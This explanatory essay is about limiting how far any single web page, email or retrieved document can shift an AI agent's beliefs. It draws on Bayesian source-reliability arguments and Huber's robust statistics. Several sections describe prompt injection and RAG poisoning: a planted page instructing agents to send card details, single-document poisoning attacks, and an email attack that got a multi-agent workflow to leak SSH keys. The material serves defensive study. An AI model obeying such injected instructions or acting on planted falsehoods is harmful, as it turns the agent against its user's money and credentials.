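# Capping how much any single input can move an AI agent's beliefs

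## What does it mean to cap the influence of one input?

An influence cap limits how far any single piece of outside material can change what an AI agent believes or does. An agent here is a language model that reads material such as web pages, emails and files and takes actions through software tools over several steps. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, so some of what an agent reads comes from people who want it to reach a false conclusion or act against its user. Many defences try to recognise and remove hostile text, or train the model to resist it. A cap limits the effect of every item, honest or hostile, so it can protect the agent even when nobody has spotted the hostile one. However, a document that is surprising but true also changes a capped agent's beliefs less than it should.

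Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a certain space heater is under a safety recall, and to order one if it is not. The agent opens ten pages. Nine are ordinary (shop listings, a consumer forum, two news stories about a recall over a faulty thermostat), and an attacker wrote the tenth. That page might contain a forged notice that the regulator has lifted the recall, or it might instruct AI systems to send the user's card details to an outside site. If the agent buys the dangerous heater or sends the card details, one page has outweighed the other nine. Under a cap, the tenth page could still shift the agent's conclusion, but by at most a fixed amount, however official the forgery looked.

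### How outside text reaches the model

Outside text reaches the model through retrieval, tools and the agent's saved notes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question using documents it fetches. An embedding model turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The system ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match those of the question and copies the top few into the context, which is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output. Tools such as a browser, a mail client or a program return text that is also added to the context. Agents save notes for later use, so text from a hostile page can return days later looking like the agent's own memory.

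*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes the process as a loop. Each observation enters the context and changes the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent uses those beliefs to form a plan and acts on it, and the action leads to a new observation. An early falsehood can therefore determine what the agent looks at next.

Nothing in this process limits what one passage can do. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and all ten pages as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Older software solved a similar problem with hard boundaries. A database can accept a customer's name in a form that it will never execute as a command, and a processor can mark a region of memory as data only. An ordinary language model has no such boundary inside its context. The transformer, the design behind nearly all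 current language models, combines information through attention rather than by giving each page one vote. Attention amounts to a weighted average over the tokens in the context. The weights add up to one, but no rule caps a passage's share, and a single passage may receive almost all the weight. Training can make a model less likely to accept claims from odd pages, but a cleverly written page may overcome that tendency.

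### Injected instructions and poisoned evidence

The two versions of the tenth page work differently. The line about card details is an injected instruction, which is text in outside material that the model obeys as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It changes what the agent is trying to do, without necessarily changing its beliefs about heaters or recalls. The forged notice is poisoned evidence, which is false information that someone planted so that the agent would believe it. An agent that acts on the notice is still doing the task its user gave it, but based on false beliefs.

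The difference matters for the choice of defence. A model that never obeyed commands from web pages could still be fooled by the forged notice, which contains no command. Limiting how far one page can move the agent's estimate of whether the recall stands would reduce the forgery's effect. It would not protect the card details, because that attack does not depend on the estimate. Some texts share features of both attacks. For example, a page that falsely claims the user's employer requires all purchases to go through a certain reseller gives no order, but it redirects the purchase as effectively as an order would.

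### Belief, odds and the weight of evidence

To bound the movement of a belief, one needs a scale on which to measure it. The usual one starts from probability. Say that after nine pages the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the recall is over. The odds for a claim are its probability divided by the probability against it, here 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a notice like this one is 30 times more probable when a recall has ended than when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 30. Bayes' rule, the standard law for revising probabilities, then gives

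new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 30 ≈ 3.33

or a probability of about 0.77. One page has taken the agent from 90% confidence that the recall stands to 77% confidence that it is over.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of the claim start at ln(1/9) = −2.20, the notice adds ln 30 = 3.40, and the result is 1.20. Each independent piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the agent believed before, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 3.40 raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.77, but raises 0.9 only to 0.996. Log-odds are therefore a natural scale for a cap. If no page could move the log-odds by more than ln 3, about 1.10, the forged notice would leave the odds at 1 to 3, and the agent would believe there is a 25% chance that the recall is over.

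All this presumes that a language model has beliefs. Here, a belief is a probability that somebody can measure, and the word carries no claim about an inner life. One can ask the model for the number, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, or train a small separate predictor, called a probe, to read it from the model's internal activity. These readings can disagree. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared asking with probing in three open-weight models as they played games with hidden information, including a poker variant and repeated two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The probes came closer to the truth in four of five comparisons, but the internal estimates relied too heavily on the first and latest observations and drifted away from what Bayes' rule requires over long games. The sum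 above therefore describes how an ideal reasoner would update, and anyone who builds a cap into a real system has to specify which reading it bounds.

### Measuring influence

The influence of an input is the difference between what the agent believes or does with that input and what it believes or does without it. To measure it, one runs the agent on all ten pages, takes one page away, runs the agent again and compares. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, a framework for tracing which documents shaped an answer, express the comparison as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write P for the model's distribution over possible outputs with every document in the context, and Q for its distribution with one document gone. Then

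influence = D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm has base 2, and the value is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model's answers follow the beliefs in the worked example. With the forged notice, P gives 0.77 to "recall over" and 0.23 to "recall stands", while Q gives 0.1 and 0.9. The influence comes to about 1.26 nats. With the ln 3 cap in place it would be 0.09.

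The formula gives most weight to outputs that are likely with the document but nearly impossible without it. This suits cases where a document hijacks an agent. If a page raises the chance that the agent sends out the card details from one in a million to one in two, its influence is about 6.2 nats. Limiting KL divergence also limits changes in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a document with an influence of K nats cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than √(K/2), so a cap of 0.02 nats would limit any such change to ten percentage points.

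Comparing only the two final answers is simpler but can miss much of an input's influence. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to "recall stands" without a certain page and 55% with it. The final answer is the same both times, so this comparison would show no influence. But the page's influence is 0.69 nats, and a second, independent page of equal force would lower the probability to 7%.

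Faizan and Alharthi's software did not expose the model's token-by-token probabilities, so they scored influence from the output text. Changes in the answer's wording made up 80% of the score, and changes in the list of cited documents made up the other 20%. They proved that a changed answer is good evidence of influence. If the model always picks its most likely token and is almost certain of it, any change in the answer implies a KL divergence of at least about half a nat at the token where the two answers first differ. An unchanged answer does not show that the influence was small, because the probabilities can shift a lot before a different token becomes the most likely.

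A model's citations are also a poor guide to which documents influenced its answer. Faizan and Alharthi ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document. The model's citations matched the right documents with a score of 71.55%, but only 53.53% of its answers were correct. They then examined one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One document that the model cited had only weak influence, and seven that it did not cite changed the output. This is a single example, and the threshold for "influential" was normally the median score among the documents for that question, so about half of them pass however small their effects are. The count of seven is therefore little indication of how large the effects were.

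The full run did not measure influence, because doing so with ten documents takes eleven runs of the model per question. Leave-one-out guardrails, which make this comparison before an agent acts, need just as many runs. Attackers with many documents can also exploit the method, because when two pages carry the same falsehood, removing either one changes little.

### Where a cap can sit

A designer can place a limit at three points between reading and acting. One is the stored belief. The agent keeps an explicit record, such as a probability for "the recall is over" or a note in memory, and ordinary code outside the model restricts how far one page may change that record. The code can enforce this restriction exactly, but it limits what the agent does only if the agent works from the record. If the raw page is still in the context, the model can respond to it directly.

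A cap on the output distribution limits how much one input, such as a page, can change the model's probabilities for its next token or choice. The system computes these probabilities with and without the page and, if the two distributions are too far apart, pulls them closer together. This can limit the effect of injected instructions as well as false facts, since both must change the output to do harm. The method requires access to the probabilities and extra runs of the model, and the small changes allowed at each token can add up over a long answer.

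The last possibility is to cap what the model does rather than what it believes. The system checks whether a single outside item accounts for a payment, a deletion or a message. If one does, the system blocks the step or refers it to the user.

Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work along similar lines, into belief, intention and permission. They propose scoring each action by multiplying trust in the agent's beliefs by trust in its plan, then dividing by the action's danger. The system allows the action if the score is above a high threshold, asks the user to confirm it if the score is in a middle band, and refuses it if the score is lower. In their survey, most existing defences address belief or intention and neglect permission. They also prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no program can decide in advance for every possible agent whether it will stay within its permissions.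 This doesn't rule out code that blocks a payment when the agent attempts it, because that code doesn't need to predict anything. Their other objection, that a step can look harmless by itself and still prepare for a harmful one, is harder to answer.

The choice among the three places matters partly because a cap on an agent's beliefs alone does not guarantee anything about its actions. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the models' actions did not follow closely from their beliefs. Acting optimally on the beliefs that the probes read out would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, and steering a model's internal state toward a given belief had only a weak effect on its actions. These models had at most 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may connect belief and action better.

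### How much one document can do now

Earlier poisoning attacks on RAG systems either needed several planted documents or worked only on simple questions. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that uses a single poisoned document and targets questions that link several facts. For the attack to work, the retrieval system must pick the document out of a large knowledge base, and the model must then rely on it over what it learned in training. Across six popular models, AuthChain succeeded significantly more often than earlier methods and was better at evading RAG defences.

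It used to be unclear whether an agent would retrieve injected instructions at all, because many tests simply placed the hostile text in the model's context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested both retrieval and the model's reaction. It used natural questions and eleven standard search collections from fields such as news, finance and science, and it let the attacker plant one item without seeing the rest of the collection. Plain hostile text was never retrieved, but text optimised for the expected question was retrieved almost every time, across eight embedding models and for as little as $0.21 per question. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a topic that many genuine messages also covered. A single poisoned email led GPT-4o, in a workflow of several cooperating agents, to send out SSH keys (credentials that give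 access to remote computers) in about 80% of trials.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. The newest rates come from system cards, the safety reports that laboratories issue with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on indirect injection attacks, in which the malicious instruction sits in third-party content, not the user's message. The share of these attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra's resistance, so a different kind of attacker might succeed more often.

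Anthropic also reports progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent of the slightly older Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

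Such numbers depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios resist every attempt and others are breached early. If they were independent, the 17.8% rate would have passed 99.9% well before the 200th attempt, and a rate of 0.21% would grow to about 34% over 200 attempts. That 34% is probably too high for an attacker who repeats the same attempt, and it may be too low for one who learns from each failure.

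Attacks also still succeed against the newest systems. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its benchmark *FrontierBreach*. The benchmark is built around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the finding.

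The laboratories' injection rates are low, but they are averages over the attacks that testers tried, whereas a cap is meant to hold for any text. The rates also cover only instructions that the agent obeyed, not falsehoods planted on a page without instructions, so an agent with an injection rate of 0.21% might still believe the falsehood and buy the heater.

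## How far should one document move a careful reasoner?

A reasoner who applies Bayes' rule and allows for hostile authors already has a limit on how far one document can move a belief, because a hostile author might have written the document even if its claim were false. The limit depends on how common hostile documents are and how likely an attacker is to make that particular claim. A cap therefore need not depart from correct reasoning, although it seemed to in the space-heater example, where Bayes' rule used a likelihood ratio of 30 for the forged notice and the cap cut it to 3.

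### A ceiling from doubt about the source

Let e be the probability, before anyone reads the document, that its author is hostile. An honest author makes the claim with probability a if it is true and b if it is false, since honest people also make mistakes. A hostile author makes it with probability q whatever the truth, because the attack needs the claim either way. Suppose too that the author's honesty has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. If it is true, the document could come from an honest author, with probability (1 − e)a, or from a hostile one, with probability eq. If it is false, these probabilities are (1 − e)b and eq. So

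likelihood ratio = [(1 − e)a + eq] / [(1 − e)b + eq]

A document that honest authors would hardly ever produce by mistake has a very small b. This shrinks the denominator, but never below eq. As b goes to zero, the ratio approaches a ceiling:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 + (1 − e)a / (eq)

Suppose the prior odds for a claim are 1 to 1,000. Honest authors always make the claim when it is true (a = 1), and make it one time in a million when it is false (b = 0.000001). A reader who assumes the document is honest uses a likelihood ratio of a/b, or one million, and becomes 99.9% confident in the claim. Now suppose one document in a hundred is hostile (e = 0.01), and every hostile document makes this claim (q = 1). The ratio drops to just under 100, and the reader gives the claim a probability of only about 9%. Reducing honest mistakes to one in a billion would barely change that probability. The reader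 learns more about the document than about the claim, because the probability that the document is hostile rises from 1% to 91%.

The same calculation applies to the forged recall notice. Suppose its ratio of 30 came from honest sites, which carry such a notice 30% of the time when a recall has ended and 1% of the time when it has not. If 5% of pages are hostile and half of those would carry the notice, the ratio falls to about 9, and the agent's belief that the recall is over reaches 50% instead of 77%. Even if honest sites never carried the notice during an active recall, the ratio could not exceed 12.4, which would give 58%. An official-looking seal doesn't raise this ceiling if attackers can copy it, because hostile pages will have it too. Publication on the regulator's own website does raise it, because hostile authors can rarely publish there, which makes e smaller.

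### Miracles and telepathy

If a hostile author is as likely to make a claim as an honest author who knows it to be true (q = a), the ceiling is 1/e. One document can then raise the claim's probability above 1/2 only if the prior odds for the claim were greater than e, meaning that the claim was initially more plausible than a hostile author.

David Hume proposed a similar test in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He wrote that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. The philosopher John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, argues that this maxim is correct but nearly empty, because it only requires the event to be more probable than not given the testimony. Hume wanted a stronger conclusion. In early editions of the essay he claimed that no testimony could ever make a miracle probable, but in the 1768 edition he claimed only that none ever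 had.

Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, considers a miracle with a prior probability of one in a hundred million and a religious witness who would almost certainly report it if it happened. For her report to make the miracle more likely than not, the chance that she would report it falsely must be below about one in a hundred million. Hume thought that religious witnesses were too prone to self-deception and pious fraud ever to be that reliable. Earman replies that probability theory does not fix the rate of false reports, so people who reason correctly can still disagree about it. Philosophers who have defended Hume against Earman include Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, and Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*.

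Earman accepts one version of Hume's point, at least for cases where a false report can take only one form. For any witness who might lie or err, there is a story too improbable to believe on that witness's word alone. It does not follow that some stories are too improbable for any witness to establish. An agent should therefore set the ceiling according to both the source and the claim. An improbable claim needs a better source, or several, but it can still be established.

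The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, applied the same reasoning to an experiment on extrasensory perception. Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance predicted 7,420, give or take 77. At face value, the result favours telepathy over chance by a factor of about 10^136. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion, so if he had considered only these two explanations, he would have been practically certain of telepathy. He remained unconvinced because other explanations, such as recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and fabrication, could produce the reported score about as easily. He considered each of them more probable than telepathy, so a higher score would only have made him more confident that one of them was true.

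Jaynes was later on the other side of this argument, when he and a colleague developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the standard technique. People did not believe the figure at first, though he thought they would have believed a claim of 50% at once. He won them over by distributing free programs that let them test the method on their own data. In terms of the formula, this lowered e and so raised the ceiling, which an even more impressive result would not have done.

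### Which claims an attacker would make

The quantity q is the chance that a hostile document would make this claim rather than another. It affects the ceiling as much as e does, since only their product appears in the denominator. The table keeps e at 1%, a at 1 and the prior odds at 1 to 1,000, and assumes that honest authors never make the claim falsely.

| Chance that a hostile document makes this claim (q) | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of the claim |
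|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 991 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9,901 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 99,001 | 99% |

Richard Price, who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published, used a similar point against Hume. People readily believe a newspaper that reports the winning number in a lottery, although any particular number had a tiny prior probability of winning. Earman describes how the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace analyzed such cases. Suppose a witness to a lottery draw is wrong one time in ten, and her errors are spread evenly over the losing numbers. If she says that ticket 79 won, the probability that it did is 90%, however many tickets there are. With 1,000 tickets, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 8,991, because if 79 had lost, she would have had only about one chance in 10,000 of naming it.

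Suppose the same witness, who still errs one time in ten, watches someone draw a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and says the ball was white. The prior probability is one in a thousand, as in the lottery, but her report raises it only to 1 in 112. Whenever she misreports a black ball she must call it white, so the likelihood ratio is only 9.

A witness's motive can make the lottery case like the urn case. Laplace imagined a witness with "some interest in choosing 79", perhaps because of a side bet. If all her false reports name 79, the probability that 79 won falls from 90% to 1 in 112. Price accepted that improbable events can make testimony suspect through "their tendency to influence the principles of deceit in the human mind". An announcement that a heater recall is over is like the report of 79, because a seller of the heater gains if people believe it. By contrast,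 an attacker faking the recalled batch number has thousands of wrong numbers to choose from and usually no reason to prefer one.

### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence Is Common* that enormous updates are routine. He once told someone his name, and he guesses that the listener would then have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence said "Mark Xu". The prior odds for that name were at best 1 to 1,000,000, so the remark had a likelihood ratio of at least 20,000,000, or about 24 bits of evidence. His other examples include a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who says that they can juggle. He also concludes that working through Bayes' rule explicitly may bias people towards middling probabilities.

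His arithmetic is consistent with the ceiling. If people who give a false name choose each name about as often as it occurs in the population, q for "Mark Xu" is around one in a million. With e at 1%, the ceiling is about 99 million, well above the ratio Xu needs. The bet at 20 to 1 only requires that fewer than about one person in 21 gives a false name. Most of the 24 bits go into picking out one name from a million, and the remark gives much less evidence about whether the speaker is honest.

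One reader replied that he would be suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. That name may be no rarer than Xu's, but a joker is much more likely to choose it. If q were one in a hundred, the ceiling would be about 9,900, and a prior of one in a million would rise only to about 1%. Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that if one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no licence can make anyone more than 99.9% sure of even an ordinary name. He argued that huge likelihood ratios mostly make improbable ideas worth considering, and much more rarely make probable ideas nearly certain.

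Herreshoff's point matters for an agent that pays bills. If 1% of emailed invoices are fraudulent, an invoice can correctly raise the agent's belief in a particular account number from one in a billion to 99%. One payment in a hundred would still go to a thief, who chose the account number deliberately even though it looks arbitrary to the agent. Xu is therefore right that large updates are often justified, but a large update can still leave too much doubt for a dangerous action.

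*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives an example of a statement that is almost worthless as evidence. Someone asks the writer whether he is evil, and he says no. Bad people would also say no, so the likelihood ratio is below 2. The formula above does not apply here because it assumes that the source's honesty is independent of the claim. The same problem arises when a page calls itself trustworthy, since that claim is false exactly when the page's author is hostile. The ratio is then the chance that an honest author would make the claim divided by the chance that a hostile author would. It is probably close to 1, and may be lower if scammers insist on their honesty more often than honest people do.

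### Where the estimate of trust comes from

So far e has been given, but in practice a reader has to estimate it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, study a source that is fully reliable with probability r and otherwise reports at random. This is the model above with e = 1 − r, a = 1 and b = 0, so the ceiling is 1 + r/[(1 − r)q]. The formula also covers an attacker who does not act at random, as long as the hostile reports are unrelated to the truth. If r and q are both one half, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a probability of 50% to 75%.

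Many documents report evidence for a claim and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. A page might say that large shops are selling the heater again, which would be more likely if the recall had ended. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, the reported evidence occurs with probability 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false. The same report raises the probability of the claim only from 50% to 62.5%, because the source may be bad and even an honest report may point the wrong way.

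A report can also change the reader's trust in its source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees an acquaintance endorse the opposite view. She should trust the acquaintance less but, if she had thought the acquaintance reliable, also become a little less sure of her own view. But if readers judge sources this way, those who start with a false belief will lose trust in people who contradict it and gain trust in people who repeat it. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models solves this problem. An alternative is to compare a source's past claims with what turned out to be true, but that requires another way to find out the truth.

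The second model in their comparison, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, also allows for sources that systematically say the opposite of the truth. When such sources are rare, they make little difference. If hostile authors made the claim only when it was false, the ceiling in the first example would be 99 instead of 100. But if 60% of documents came from such authors, the ratio would be at most 0.67, and reading the claim would make it less probable. An attacker who knew that a reader reasoned this way could discredit a true statement by publishing it.

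Independent sources can together exceed the ceiling on any one of them, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Earman shows that enough independent witnesses can establish any claim with a prior above zero, as long as each is somewhat more likely to report it when it is true than when it is false. Their agreement can even make an odd claim more credible than an ordinary one, which Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise names a suspect at random. With two suspects, one witness makes the named suspect 75% likely to be guilty, and a second naming the same person raises this to 90%. With 100 suspects, the figures are 50.5% and 99%, because two unreliable witnesses would rarely agree by chance. The calculation assumes the witnesses are independent, so it fails if one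 attacker wrote both statements.

### A derived ceiling and a fixed cap

When q = a, the fixed cap of ln 3 from the heater example equals the ceiling for a source with a one-in-three chance of being hostile. That cap may be about right for an anonymous page that recommends a product, but it is far too strict for the regulator's own database. It also prevents an agent from learning arbitrary details. If a particular order number has a prior probability of one in a million, reading the confirmation email can raise it to only about three in a million.

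The derived ceiling avoids these problems and, if the estimates behind it are correct, wastes no evidence. But an attacker can gain by corrupting those estimates. If an agent puts e at 0.01% for a website where the true figure is 1%, the ceiling rises from 100 to 10,000, and the claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 reaches 91% instead of 9%. A fixed cap still holds when the agent trusts the wrong website, because it does not depend on e or q.

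The two limits also affect ordinary evidence differently. With e at 1% and a and q at 1, doubt about the source reduces a face-value ratio of 10 to 9.2 and a ratio of 100 to about 50. A fixed cap at 100 would leave both unchanged and reduce only larger ratios. The statistician Peter Huber's clipped likelihood ratio also uses a fixed cap. He derived it by asking which test performs best when the data are contaminated in the worst possible way.

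## What does robust statistics prove about limiting each observation's pull?

Huber's clipped ratio comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still give usable answers when some of the data are wrong. Suppose an agent looks up the price of a replacement thermostat on ten pages. Nine list prices from $9.60 to $10.40, ten cents apart, and the tenth lists $1,000. The mean is $109, far from all ten prices. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth prices in order, is $10.05. If the tenth price were $1 million, the mean would exceed $100,000, but the median would still be $10.05.

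Throwing out the odd price first would fail under a common rule, which discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The $1,000 price raises the standard deviation to about $313, so it lies only 2.85 standard deviations out, and no value in a sample of ten can lie further out than that. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, adds that several outliers can mask one another, so a cleaning step rejects none of them.

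### Two measures of robustness

The influence function measures how fast an estimate moves when a small share of the data sits at some point x. Write T(F) for the estimate from data with distribution F, and F_t for the same distribution after a share t of it has moved to x. Then

IF(x) = the limit, as t goes to 0, of [T(F_t) − T(F)] / t

Frank Hampel developed the influence function, IF(x), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Moving 1% of the data to x therefore shifts the estimate by roughly 0.01 × IF(x).

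For the mean, the influence function IF(x) is x minus the mean, so it has no limit. For the median, IF(x) depends only on which side of the median x lies. With normal data, it is about plus or minus 1.25 standard deviations, however extreme x is.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. The ordinary mean is the value T at which the residuals, x − T, add up to zero. Huber's estimator first clips each residual at a constant k:

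Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ(r) = max(−k, min(k, r))

With k set at $1, the nine ordinary prices contribute 90 − 9T and the odd one contributes 1, so the contributions sum to zero when T is $10.11. On normal data, with k at one standard deviation, the influence function never exceeds 1.46. Clipping makes the estimate slightly less precise when the data are clean. The estimate approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k nears zero. Huber also worked out which k minimizes the worst-case variance when a known share of otherwise normal data may come from any symmetric distribution. This k is about 1.95 standard deviations if 1% of the data are bad, 1.14 if 10% are, and 0.55 if 40% are.

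The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel introduced it in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983. With ten prices, a single false one can push the mean arbitrarily far, while it takes five to do the same to the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that his clipped estimator also has a breakdown point of one half. That is the highest possible for any estimator that rises by a dollar whenever every price rises by a dollar.

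An attacker rarely needs to move an estimate arbitrarily far. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) calculate how much of the data it takes to move an estimate by a chosen amount. If all ten pages are honest, the tenth price is $10.00 and k is $1, an attacker needs five pages to break Huber's estimator but only three to raise it by 50 cents. Ke and Avella Medina also calculate how many observations it takes to reverse the result of a statistical test, a number that matters more to an agent deciding whether to buy something.

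### Huber's test

Whether a recall stands is a yes-or-no question, and Huber's best-known result for such questions is a test between two hypotheses. The standard test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold, so a single ratio near zero or infinity can decide the outcome. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, replaced each ratio r with

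max(c′, min(c″, r))

and multiplied the clipped ratios instead. He proved that, for the right limits c′ and c″, this test has the best possible worst case: whatever the bad observations look like, its highest error rate is as low as any test can achieve.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The statistician must know the exact distribution of good observations under each hypothesis. Every observation must have the same known probability e of being bad, though the bad ones may follow any distribution. Most importantly, contamination must be independent, so one bad observation does not make the next more likely to be bad. The probability e must also be small enough that the hypotheses remain distinguishable.

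The recall example shows where the two limits come from. As before, 30% of honest pages carry the notice if the recall has ended and 1% do if it has not, a ratio of 30. For a page without the notice, the ratio is 0.71. Now suppose 5% of pages are hostile. The attacker does the most damage by putting the notice on every hostile page if the recall still stands, which raises the notice's frequency from 1% to 5.95%, and by leaving it off if the recall has ended, which lowers the frequency from 30% to 28.5%.

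Huber's limits are the likelihood ratios between these two worst cases. A page with the notice now has a likelihood ratio of 28.5/5.95, or 4.8, and a page without it has one of 71.5/94.05, or 0.76. A test that is optimal against this pair of worst cases does at least as well against any other hostile behaviour. The 4.8 is lower than the 9 calculated earlier for 5% hostile pages because Huber allows hostile text to depend on which hypothesis is true, while the earlier calculation assumed that hostile pages carried the notice half the time under either hypothesis.

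Suppose the agent reads ten pages and only one has the notice. Without clipping, the ten ratios multiply to 1.3, which slightly favours the recall being over. With clipping, they multiply to 0.41, which favours the recall still standing. If two of the ten pages have the notice, clipping reduces the product from 56 to 2.6.

When 22.5% of pages are hostile, the notice appears on about 23% of pages in both worst cases, and no test can separate the hypotheses. An attacker who can also choose which honest pages to displace needs only 14.5%. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives the general limit for this stronger attacker as half the total variation distance between the two honest distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, which is 29 percentage points in the example.

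### When bad observations come together

If 5% of pages are hostile and each is hostile independently, the chance that two or more of ten are hostile is 8.6%. If an attacker instead controls all ten results 5% of the time and none of them otherwise, the average share of hostile pages is still 5%. But when the attacker controls the results and puts the notice on every page, the clipped ratios multiply to about six million, so the agent becomes almost certain of a falsehood even though clipping limited each page's pull. The correct ratio is at most 20, because ten notices would appear at least 5% of the time even if the recall stood.

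Some departures from independence do less harm. Saha and Ramdas built a version of the test that still controls false alarms when the contamination of each observation depends on earlier ones, provided that, given everything seen so far, the next observation's distribution stays within e of an uncontaminated one. The attacker who controls all ten results violates this condition, because a run of hostile pages makes the next one almost certain to be hostile. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied an attacker who sees all the data before corrupting a fixed share of them. Up to a constant factor, a test needs no more observations against this attacker than against independent contamination at a slightly higher rate. Seeing the data therefore helps the attacker little, and the test's protection comes from the limit on the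 share that can be corrupted.

That share is hard to know. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out that nobody can estimate e from the data if the contamination may take any form. In cases constructed by Vallinayagam and colleagues, a test that assumes slightly too little contamination fails completely as the data grow, while one that assumes slightly too much can need far more observations. The error can matter less in ordinary cases. In the notice example, a test that assumes 5% contamination still favours the truth, given enough pages, until about 14% of them are hostile.

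Clipping is optimal when a limited share of observations may be arbitrary, but *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) describes other models of small deviations that lead to different tests. Huber also recognised that a clipped test might discard useful information, writing that "the discordant minority might be a prime source of information" for improving the model.

### The bias that remains

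A bounded pull can still move an estimate, and if all the bad data pull the same way, collecting more data does not help. Suppose honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker puts a share e of the data far above them. Half of all the data must lie below the median, and only honest values are there, so the median moves to the point b that satisfies

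(1 − e) Φ(b) = 1/2

where Φ(b) is the share of honest values below b. The table compares this error with the estimate from the influence function, which is 1.25 × e.

| Share of bad data | Median's worst error, in standard deviations | Estimate from the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |

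At 10% contamination, the possible bias is larger than the median's sampling error once there are more than about 80 observations. Beyond that point, a larger sample mostly makes the agent more confident in a biased answer. The influence function approximates the bias well at low contamination but badly understates it near the breakdown point.

Loh's notes include a short proof that the median is unbeatable here among estimators that shift by the same amount as the data. The attacker can choose bad data that make the whole sample symmetric around b, or choose their mirror image and make it symmetric around −b. The two samples have the same shape but lie 2b apart, so the estimator's answers also differ by 2b. The true centre is zero in both cases, so at least one answer must be wrong by b or more.

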